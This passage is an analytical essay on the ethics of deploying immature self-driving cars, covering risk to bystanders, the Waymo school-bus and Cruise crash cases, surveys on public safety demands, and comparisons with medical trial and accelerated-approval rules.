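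Many of the people who bear the early risk would also live to enjoy the benefit. An extra 160 deaths in each year of early use, spread over 340 million Americans, would add about 0.5 in a million to each person's risk. The mature fleet would lower each person's risk by about 47 in a million a year. If each year of early use brought that fleet forward by five weeks, anyone alive when it arrived would avoid a risk of about 4.5 in a million. A person with a one in ten chance of living that long would roughly break even, so only the very old and the very ill would clearly lose.

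This assumes the early cars drive everywhere. If they all drove in cities with a tenth of the population, residents there would face an extra risk of nearly 5 in a million a year. The benefit would barely offset that risk even for a young resident, while people elsewhere would benefit without bearing it. Anything less than five weeks would leave the residents worse off, so whether the arrangement satisfies Hansson depends on an estimate of learning that nobody can check.

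The objection that this uses people as test subjects also concerns the company's purpose. An ordinary driver endangers pedestrians as a side effect of getting to work. A company that releases a car it knows drives worse than humans, in order to improve the car, needs pedestrians to be there. It hopes not to hit them, but it still uses them to obtain data.

Defenders could compare early deployment to letting learner drivers practise among pedestrians. A learner normally has an instructor in the next seat, and most people who bear the risk have also benefited from the arrangement, because nearly every driver was once a learner. The comparison is fair for a robotaxi with a safety driver, but one that has no safety driver and drives worse than humans is more like a learner driving alone.

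### Sparrow and Howard's two claims

Sparrow and Howard (2018), in *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, argue that selling driverless cars is wrong until they are safer than human drivers. They think that once the cars are less dangerous to third parties than human drivers are, a person at the wheel would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", and driving by hand would be wrong and should be illegal.

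They argue that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it. The public tolerates the risk of ordinary driving because transport requires it, but supports laws against drunk driving because the added risk is unnecessary. When a safer self-driving car is available, the extra danger from a human driver becomes unnecessary too.

Sparrow and Howard note that a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers, because a few young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes. A consequentialist would allow its sale. Someone with more Kantian views might object that careful drivers who switched to it would be risking their lives for other people's benefit, and might wait until the car was safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close that gap quickly.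 If engineers don't, Sparrow and Howard think governments should choose whichever option saves more lives overall.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, supply an argument for the ban on human driving, which they say Sparrow and Howard hardly defend. If two ways of achieving the same end are equally available, effective and affordable, one must not choose the way that puts other people at significantly greater risk. They would count even an extra 5 or 10% as significant. This principle explains what is wrong with drunk driving, and it would also apply to sober driving once driverless cars were as cheap, useful and easy to get as ordinary ones. That has not happened yet, since Waymo serves only some cities and doesn't sell its cars to the public.

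Bhargava and Berkey's principle also supports the claim that selling the cars too early is wrong. If a robotaxi is 20% more dangerous to others than an ordinary taxi, a passenger who takes it is choosing the riskier way to make the same journey. The company could reply that it also uses the robotaxi to learn, which it can't do with an ordinary taxi. But that defence fails if the company could learn nearly as much from a robotaxi with a safety driver.

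### Bystanders who cannot refuse

Pedestrians can't refuse to share the street with robotaxis the way passengers can refuse to ride in them. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe and had not agreed to take part in the test.

Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so a lack of consent can't rule out every new car. In case A, a government needs no more permission from each pedestrian than it would to lower a speed limit. Consent matters much more when the new car adds to the danger, as it does in case B and when a company releases a car that drives worse than people do.

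Some developers have suggested that bystanders should adapt. Borenstein and colleagues report that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng advised pedestrians to be lawful and considerate around driverless cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that when the industry promised to eliminate traffic deaths, it did not say that everyone would have to learn to behave differently. Another proposal is for cyclists to carry electronic beacons. Borenstein and colleagues fear that designers would come to rely on the beacons, making it more dangerous to cycle without one. Cyclists would then have to buy a beacon to avoid a risk that others had created.

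The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Individual consent is usually impossible in such an experiment, unlike in a clinical trial, so in a 2016 paper he proposed sixteen conditions for judging whether one is acceptable. They fall into four groups:

- To limit harm, there should be no other reasonable way to learn the same things. Those in charge should monitor the effects, contain the risks, expand gradually, and be able and willing to change course or stop. They should also avoid locking society into the technology or making it less resilient.
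- To do some good, the experiment should have benefits that people can reasonably expect, and it should be clear who is responsible for what.
- To respect people's choices, the organisers should inform the subjects, let them influence the experiment and let them withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it.
- To be fair, the experiment should distribute its hazards and benefits justly and either exclude vulnerable people or give them extra protection or benefit. Those in charge should reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

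San Francisco's experience in August 2023 shows how hard some of these conditions are to meet. State regulators allowed two companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, despite objections from the city's own fire and transport officials. A legitimate body had approved the experiment, but the people most affected had little influence over it and could withdraw only by avoiding the streets. According to the Irish Examiner column, one car then got stuck in wet concrete, and a passenger in another was injured in a collision with a fire truck. The operator agreed to halve its fleet in the city, so it was possible to change course, at least after someone had been hurt.

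### Paying people instead of asking them

Compensation might make up for some of the missing consent. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to falling aeroplane debris. Everyone who lives under a flight path faces a one in a million risk of this. The airlines could pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or 50 cents to everyone at risk. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person, so an ex ante contractualist has no clear reason to prefer the first. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. An ex post contractualist would insist on the $500,000, and could permit flying once Jeb was sure to receive it.

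Similar payments could improve case B. At $13 million a life, roughly the value that American transport officials use, each pedestrian's extra risk is worth $130 a year and each occupant's added safety is worth $520. Every occupant could pay a pedestrian $130 and still be $390 better off. If the payment were slightly larger, the new cars would arguably work to the pedestrians' advantage, as Hansson requires. But a pedestrian who would rather have the safer street still can't refuse the deal. Compensation is also a much better remedy for a broken leg than for a death, because no payment can restore a dead person to the position they would otherwise have been in.

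Liability gives the maker a reason to prevent injuries. Koopman and Widen propose holding the manufacturer responsible when a computer drives in a way that would be negligent for a person. They would let victims sue for ordinary negligence, which is cheaper than proving that a product was defective. However, liability leaves the decision about the risk with the company. Lundgren recounts that Ford knew its Pinto could explode in some circumstances and rejected a possible remedy after weighing its costs and benefits. A company that can afford the damages may expose people to a risk they would not have accepted.

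### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must usually stop when a school bus extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October. In November, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since August, including five times after the company said it had updated their software.

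The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses picked up and dropped off children, but Waymo continued. In December it recalled 3,067 cars to change their software, without taking them off the road. More than 20 passes had been reported in Austin by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. None of the passes reported by then had injured a child. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, but accepted that they should drive better around school buses.

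Waymo's cars may have been no worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Counts by bus drivers suggest that Americans illegally pass school buses about 40 million times in a school year, or about 16 times per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would make 19 illegal passes in about 1.2 million miles, and Waymo probably drove further than that in Austin between August and November. The comparison is rough because it uses a national estimate for human drivers but a single district's records for Waymo.

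Stopping the service at those hours would also have put people at risk. By Waymo's figures, its cars in Austin prevent about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles. If a pause had moved 100,000 miles a week to human drivers, they would have caused about one more injury crash a month. Fewer than one in a million illegal passes by human drivers kills a child. Unless Waymo's software was much worse than people at noticing children in the road, the pause would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

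The reduction in total harm is therefore a reason to keep the cars in service, but it doesn't justify tolerating the fault. Waymo could repair the software and keep all the other benefits. Until the repair worked, it could have kept its cars off particular streets when buses were due, which would have given up much less than a general pause. A consequentialist should want these measures as much as Hansson would, since they reduce total harm further.

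Koopman and Widen add that courts don't let people offset their faults in this way. Someone with a perfect driving record for 40 years is still guilty if they run a red light while drunk. They also imagine a fleet that halves all road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. If the makers could fix that fault at a reasonable cost, nobody would accept the lower death toll as an excuse for not fixing it. If they couldn't, withdrawing the fleet would double the number of deaths, which would be hard to justify to the families of the additional victims.

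Austin's school police said that 98% of drivers caught passing a school bus once were not caught again, whereas Waymo kept doing it. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person encounters few school buses, while Waymo's software drives cars all over the city. The five passes after the update are more serious, because they suggest that Waymo couldn't yet tell whether its repair had worked, and the case for leaving its cars near school buses depended on a quick repair.

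## Why the public asks for more than parity with humans

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, although human drivers may have been no better at stopping for the district's buses. Most survey respondents also want a self-driving car to be much safer than a human driver. Anyone setting a deployment threshold has to decide whether that demand is a mistake or a sensible precaution.

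### Four to five times as safe

The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in China, in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Each person considered several death rates, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they would never accept each rate, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it. About half answered for human-driven cars and the rest for self-driving ones.

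The researchers counted "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance, and fitted curves showing how acceptance of each kind of car fell as deaths rose. They used the curves to find the death rate that a given share of people would accept. To be accepted by the same share of people, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which the researchers called the tolerable level. Half of the respondents hoped for about one hundredth of the risk of current traffic, and the researchers used this as the "broadly acceptable" level.

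*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) used the same method with 549 South Koreans and found a similar ratio. The table shows the death rates that half the respondents in each country would accept.

| Deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 188 | 85 |
| Accepted from human-driven cars | 2.1 | 10 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |

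These answers make the hundredfold standard hard to take literally. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human drivers only if they killed about a ninetieth as many people as they do now, yet presumably few of them want to ban driving. People can find a number of deaths "hard to accept" and still travel by car. The ratio of four or five is more believable, because both groups answered the same question and probably exaggerated in the same way.

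A simpler test in South Korea gave a compatible result. Students rated their willingness to ride in a taxi with average safety at about 6 out of 10 if a person drove it and 4.6 if a computer did. When a separate group of 120 young Koreans considered a self-driving taxi five times as safe, they rated their willingness at 5.6, not significantly different from the rating for the human-driven taxi. They still found the self-driving taxi more frightening. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference, and the participants were mostly students, who may be more open to new technology than their parents.

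### Drivers who think they are better than average

People might demand more than parity with human drivers because they overrate their own driving. In *How safe is safe enough*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, which is the safety level at which RAND's early-release scenario starts. People who rated their own driving higher wanted the car to be safer.

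An answer of 66% could be true for most drivers. If a fifth of drivers caused four-fifths of all crashes, the rest would crash 75% less than average. The researchers' second survey, of 896 Americans, avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves. The median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of the country, when the correct figure for a typical driver is 50%.

The researchers then tested whether correcting people's overconfidence would lower the level of safety they demand. They recruited 1,925 people online and told half of them that most people overrate themselves. Those people ranked their own driving at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but not detectably less from a self-driving car. Across both groups, people wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers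 and a computer to be safer than 79%. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to explain why people demand more safety from a computer.

Polls also show widespread fear. Shariff and colleagues cite surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after the Uber death in Tempe. In AAA's later surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025, when 13% said they would trust such a car.

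### Objecting to experiments

A company that releases an immature car to learn from it is running an experiment, and many people object to experiments even when the alternatives being compared seem harmless. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that might prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, and others read that it was put on a poster in every treatment room. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster, and some versions added that the hospital would later adopt whichever saved more lives.

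Participants rated the badge 3.9, the poster 4.4 and the experiment 2.7 on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Yet the experiment exposed patients only to the badge or the poster, both of which people had approved of. In the studies where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of those judging an experiment complained that patients had not consented or had no warning, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging a single policy. Nothing suggested that the director had asked the patients under a single policy either. Doctors and nurses objected to the experiment about as strongly as other people did.

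The research blog Data Colada offered a less puzzling explanation. Some people dislike one policy and some dislike the other, and an experiment includes both. Data Colada estimated that participants would have given the policy they liked less an average rating of 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 average for experiments. Meyer's scenario about driverless car design fits this explanation well. About 12% of people objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment, so everyone who objected to the experiment could have done so because they disliked one of the policies.

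Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. The exception was driverless cars, where 42% ranked the experiment best. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, later reported too little evidence for a general aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mažar's closest copy of the original study had reproduced the effect, and that the other versions changed too many details at once. The aversion is probably real for hospital trials, but there is little evidence of it for driverless cars.

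If the aversion to trials does extend to cars, a company that launches its cars across a whole city may face fewer complaints than one that runs a controlled trial, even though the trial would endanger fewer people and teach the company more. Being open about uncertainty might reduce this aversion. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public, and found the least aversion to trials of new drugs and vaccines for COVID-19. The researchers had suspected that people dislike trials partly because they think experts should already know the answer, and nobody could reasonably expect that with a new disease.

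It is still reasonable to object to a car that its maker knows is worse than a human driver. The hospital studies compared two options that people considered acceptable, and such a car is not an acceptable option.

### Mistakes or good reasons

The argument that the public's demand is a mistake rests on the deaths that waiting for safer cars would allow. If human drivers would cause 400 deaths a year over 1% of American travel, cars three times as safe would cause about 133. A country that insisted on cars five times as safe would have about 267 more deaths for each year it waited than if it had deployed the first cars.

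People also make choices that are hard to justify by their own interests. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The first vaccine's risk is nearly twice the second's combined risk of 1.01%. Koehler and Gershoff attributed the choice to *betrayal aversion*, a special dislike of being hurt by something meant to protect us. Companies that advertise self-driving cars mainly as a way to save lives may provoke the same reaction when one of the cars kills somebody.

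One defense of the public's demand appeals to choice and control. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from activities people choose, such as skiing, with death rates from risks society imposes on them, such as electricity generation. He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk when it is voluntary, though he assumed that they had accepted whatever risks they were living with. Still, people can want to choose their own risks without miscalculating them. A driver can stay sober and slow down in the rain, while a passenger in a robotaxi has to rely on the company. But a passenger in an ordinary taxi also has to rely on the driver, and a pedestrian controls neither vehicle. Choice and control therefore can't fully explain why people want a computer to be safer than a taxi driver.

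Accountability and profit also help explain why the public asks for more than parity. A careless driver may die in the crash or go to prison for it, while a robotaxi company's executives are usually far from the crash and earn money from every mile. People can reasonably ask more of someone who profits from a risk and bears little of it. But making companies liable for injuries and requiring them to publish crash data would address that complaint more directly than requiring their cars to be five times as safe as human drivers.

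The best reason to ask for a large safety margin is doubt about the developer's figures. Liu and colleagues told students in China and South Korea that a self-driving taxi was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students still trusted it less than a human-driven taxi, and in the statistical analysis, lower trust rather than greater fear accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk. Perhaps they didn't believe the researchers. In real life they would have grounds for doubt, because a flattering baseline can make about as much difference as the extra safety people ask for, as Koopman and Widen point out.

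People who can't check a company's comparison are therefore sensible to ask that the system be four or five times as safe as a human driver. The argument weakens once outsiders have checked the record, as the American insurers did for Waymo's crashes, and it would not justify writing a fivefold margin into law. If doubt about the company's figures is the main reason people ask for a margin, they should ask for less after an independent audit, but neither Liu's surveys nor Shariff's tested whether they do.

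### Backlash

Even a mistaken demand matters if an angry public can stop a technology. In the earlier example, cars 20% more dangerous than human drivers added 160 deaths a year, and the mature fleet would save 16,000 lives a year. Suppose each year of early use also brings a 10% chance of a crash shocking enough to delay the mature fleet by a year. The expected loss from that delay is 1,600 lives, ten times the direct deaths. To save as many lives as it loses, each year of early use would then have to bring the mature fleet forward by about 40 days, rather than the fewer than four days needed without that risk.

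Even cars that are safer than human drivers can cause a shocking crash, so Liu and colleagues warn that RAND's low threshold might backfire. But they also recognise that requiring cars to be five times as safe as people could deny them the road experience they need to become that safe. The size of the backlash is a guess in either case. It is also risky for a company to include the backlash in its own calculations, because if it believes public anger leads to deaths, it could persuade itself that hiding a crash saves lives.

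### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise says its car could not have avoided hitting her. The car then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors, Cruise's parent company, according to ArcaMax.

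Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Electrek (2024), citing an investigation by a law firm that General Motors had hired, reported that Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the whole video, but they received only part of it because of internet problems. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging, and the company provided the video later. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

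In January 2024 the law firm concluded that Cruise had not deliberately deceived regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Fortune (2024). Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the firm's report, said the behaviour it condemned was normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. That November Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the federal regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 payment and an agreement to defer prosecution. Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion about its intent.

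Cruise had resumed testing its robotaxis with safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### The crash or the concealment

Cruise's concealment probably did more damage than the October crash. After one of its cars collided with a fire truck in August 2023, Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet at the state's request and kept operating. Regulators would probably have suspended Cruise even if it had given a prompt and full account of the October crash, since a car that drives on with a person trapped underneath has a serious fault. But they could have lifted the suspension once Cruise had fixed the fault and shown that the repair worked. After the omissions, they also had to decide whether to believe anything Cruise told them about the repair.

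It is hard to separate the effect of the concealment from that of the crash itself, because the October crash was much worse than the one in August and the state cited both the crash and the concealment as reasons for the suspension. Uber's programme also failed after the death in Tempe, which the public knew about almost at once, so a crash can badly damage a programme even when nothing is concealed.

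Neither company's failure stopped driverless cars as a whole. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco after Cruise's suspension, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles. AAA's polls also show no national rise in fear after the Cruise crash. A 10% yearly chance of losing a whole year therefore looks too pessimistic when several companies have working cars, though it might be realistic if only one did.

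A $500,000 penalty was trivial for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more harm, because Cruise could no longer run a driverless service in its home city while Waymo could. That gives other operators a strong reason to report their next serious crash in full, as long as they expect regulators to treat an honest company better than they treated Cruise.

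## How medicine approves treatments provisionally and withdraws them

California could stop Cruise's driverless cars about three weeks after the October crash because the cars needed permits that the state could withdraw. Drug regulators have worked in a similar way for decades. They let a few people take a new treatment, then more, and can reverse the decision if it turns out badly, though they are often slow to do so.

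### Trials and equipoise

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it to see whether it helps with their disease. Phase 3 compares it with the existing treatment or a placebo, usually in several hundred to several thousand randomly assigned patients.

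Starting with a few people limits the harm only if researchers wait to see the effects before dosing more. In London in March 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, but a pause of a few hours after the first injection would have spared the other five. Even large trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people, so a risk as small as RotaShield's is hard to establish before approval.

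A randomised trial gives some patients the worse treatment, though nobody knows in advance which treatment that is. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman explained in 1987 when a doctor may take part. Earlier writers had required *equipoise*, meaning that the doctor had no reason to prefer either treatment. Freedman pointed out that a hunch or one promising result would upset this balance, so hardly any trial could finish. He proposed *clinical equipoise* instead, which requires only that experts disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who favours the new drug can still enrol patients, because equally competent colleagues favour the old one, and the trial should be able to settle the disagreement.

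Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that Freedman's rule confuses research with treatment. They argued that a researcher's duty is to avoid exploiting people, and that volunteers may accept some extra risk for the sake of knowledge. This is persuasive for adults who have agreed to take part, but much less so for anyone who hasn't. Under Freedman's rule, an immature system that experts agree is worse than its baseline could not enter a trial, however much its makers would learn.

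### When to stop

Equipoise can end during a trial, as the results come in. The doctors treating the patients usually can't see those results, because knowing them might change how they treat people. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians reviews the data at intervals and can recommend stopping the trial.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false finding. If a board tests for a difference at the usual 5% level five times during a trial, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing effective or harmful at least once. Statisticians therefore set a *stopping boundary*, which requires stronger evidence at the early checks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used one in 1979.

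Suppose a trial has two equal groups and will end after 400 deaths, with the results analyzed after every 80. If the treatments are equally good, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and the difference in deaths between the groups has a standard error of √D after D deaths. With five analyses, or "looks", the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors. At the first look, the boundary is a difference of 4.56 × √80, or about 41 deaths.

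| Deaths so far | Standard errors needed | Smallest split that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.56 | 61 to 19 |
| 160 | 3.23 | 101 to 59 |
| 240 | 2.63 | 141 to 99 |
| 320 | 2.28 | 181 to 139 |
| 400 | 2.04 | 221 to 179 |

The required gap in deaths is the same at every look at the data, because the standard error grows at the same rate as the multiplier shrinks. A gap of 42 is extremely unlikely to arise by chance among the first 80 deaths, but only moderately unlikely among 400. The chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%.

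Boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since they shouldn't wait for proof that a new drug kills people before they stop giving it to volunteers. With a limit of two standard errors for harm, the board in this example would stop the trial at the first look if 49 people had died on the new drug and 31 on the old one. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because a board is most likely to stop when chance has made a real effect look larger.

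In 1989, researchers stopped part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial because 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, and doctors assumed this would prevent deaths. Without a control group, they would probably have blamed most of the 56 deaths on heart disease.

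### Approval on a stand-in measure

The heart drugs had passed a test on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless began approving some drugs on such evidence in 1992, under pressure from patients who were dying while they waited. It can give *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

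For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Researchers can measure this within months and without a control group, since tumours rarely shrink by themselves. Measuring a drug's effect on survival takes longer and requires a control group. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* that 161 of the 230 accelerated approvals for cancer up to August 2025 were based on trials in which every patient took the drug.

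The best-known study of how accelerated approvals turn out, by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim, Edward Cliff and colleagues, followed the 46 granted for cancer treatments between 2013 and 2017. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that after a median of 6.3 years, 63% had become regular approvals, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still unresolved. Only 43% had been shown in confirmatory trials to help patients live longer or better.

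Two later studies cover more drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers approvals from the start of the programme. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) also estimates how many older Americans had taken each drug and what they gained. All these studies count approvals rather than drugs, so a drug approved for two cancers counts twice.

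| Study | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Shown to help patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 20 (longer or better life) |
| Naci and colleagues, 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 27 (longer life) |
| Tibau and colleagues, 1992–2022 | 166 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 34 of the 102 converted (longer life) |
| Du and colleagues, 1992–2025, no control group | 161 | 71 | 23 | 67 | not counted |

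Conversion is therefore weak evidence that a drug lengthens life. About half of the conversions that Naci and colleagues examined again relied on surrogates, and in 11 cases a randomised trial had found no survival benefit. Some of these drugs may still help patients feel better for longer, but few trials show that they do. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in the longest study reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

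The drugs that failed stayed on sale for a median of 3.8 years after approval, and a quarter of them stayed for nearly eight years or more. Over the period that Liu's team studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Withdrawal can still be slow when a company resists, as it was with Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved Makena in 2011, a large confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the agency removed it only in 2023.

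### Whether early access was worth it

About 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for people over 65, took one of the 90 cancer treatments before its confirmatory evidence was complete. Naci and colleagues estimate that these people gained 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. But three treatments, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 produced none and four apparently shortened lives. About 30,000 people, 17% of the total, took drugs for uses that the makers later withdrew, and in 2020 the share was 26%.

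Early access to all 90 treatments cost Medicare an extra $20 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists usually consider good value. The programme still did much more good than harm to patients' health. The estimated gain may be somewhat too high, however, because the calculation assumes that confirmatory trials would have taken just as long if the drugs had not been on sale. They might have finished sooner, since patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting the placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

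After a drug gets accelerated approval, a slow confirmatory trial means more patients are harmed if the drug turns out to be bad. A faster trial would spare some of them without hurting patients who benefit from good drugs, because those drugs are already available. In practice, decisions take longer for the bad drugs. They took an average of 36 months for breast cancer treatments that did not lengthen life, compared with 16 months for those that did.

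Tibau and colleagues found a similar pattern among all converted approvals, and a partial remedy. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA approved the drug, compared with 5.6 years if it had not started. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the trial be under way before approval. Cliff pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage once an approval becomes a regular one, because it is then harder to make the company finish a trial or to withdraw its drug.

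### How many useless drugs to approve

Any approval standard lets some bad treatments through and keeps some good ones out. The FDA's usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat argue that this chance should depend on how deadly the disease is.

An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. Approving a useless drug costs each patient c₁, the harm from side effects. Rejecting a good one costs each patient c₂, the harm from the untreated disease. The researchers took both from national health statistics, on a scale from 0 for no harm to 1 for death. For any disease,

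c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people who have the disease)

where the years lived with disability count each year of illness according to its severity. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, mainly because most men with prostate cancer live with it for years. The side effects of medical treatment in general score 0.07.

The analysis assumed that a new drug is as likely to work as not, and added the harm done by the trial itself. Enrolling another participant exposes that person to a drug that may be useless, and delays a drug that may work for everybody else. A computer then searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

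| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rejecting a good drug, per patient | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Best number of patients in each group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance that a good drug passes | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and up to about twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer.

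The approval thresholds come from comparing the expected harm of each decision. If p is the chance that the drug works, given the trial's results, approving it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c₁, where c₁ is the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work. Rejecting it has an expected harm of p × c₂, where c₂ is the harm of rejecting a drug that works. Approval is better when p is greater than c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). This threshold is 0.07 / 0.78, or 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07 / 0.12, or 58%, for prostate cancer. A drug that probably doesn't work can therefore be worth taking for a dying patient with no other treatment, but not for a man with mild prostate cancer.

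This is a sound way to think about the choice, but the inputs are crude. An experimental cancer drug may be far more toxic than the average medical treatment. Assuming that half the drugs work is also generous. If only one in five drugs entering these trials worked, more than half of those that passed at the 27.9% threshold would be useless, and the best threshold would be stricter. The calculation also ignores money and treats every approval as permanent. The FDA still thinks largely in terms of fixed error rates. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that even the agency's new guidance on trials that use prior odds lists calibration to the error rate as its first approach to design.

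The same rule can be applied to a car that will turn out to be either 20% more dangerous than human drivers or 80% safer. Wrongly approving it would increase harm by 20%, while wrongly rejecting it would forgo an 80% reduction, so approval is better whenever the chance that the car is safer exceeds 20%. But the maker can cheaply improve the estimate of that chance by testing with safety drivers first, and a regulator should normally ask for this evidence before relying on the odds.

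### Approval, withdrawal or liability

A regulator can reasonably approve a product on weaker evidence if it can withdraw the product later. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model how the power to withdraw should be combined with prior approval and with liability, which makes the firm pay for harm.

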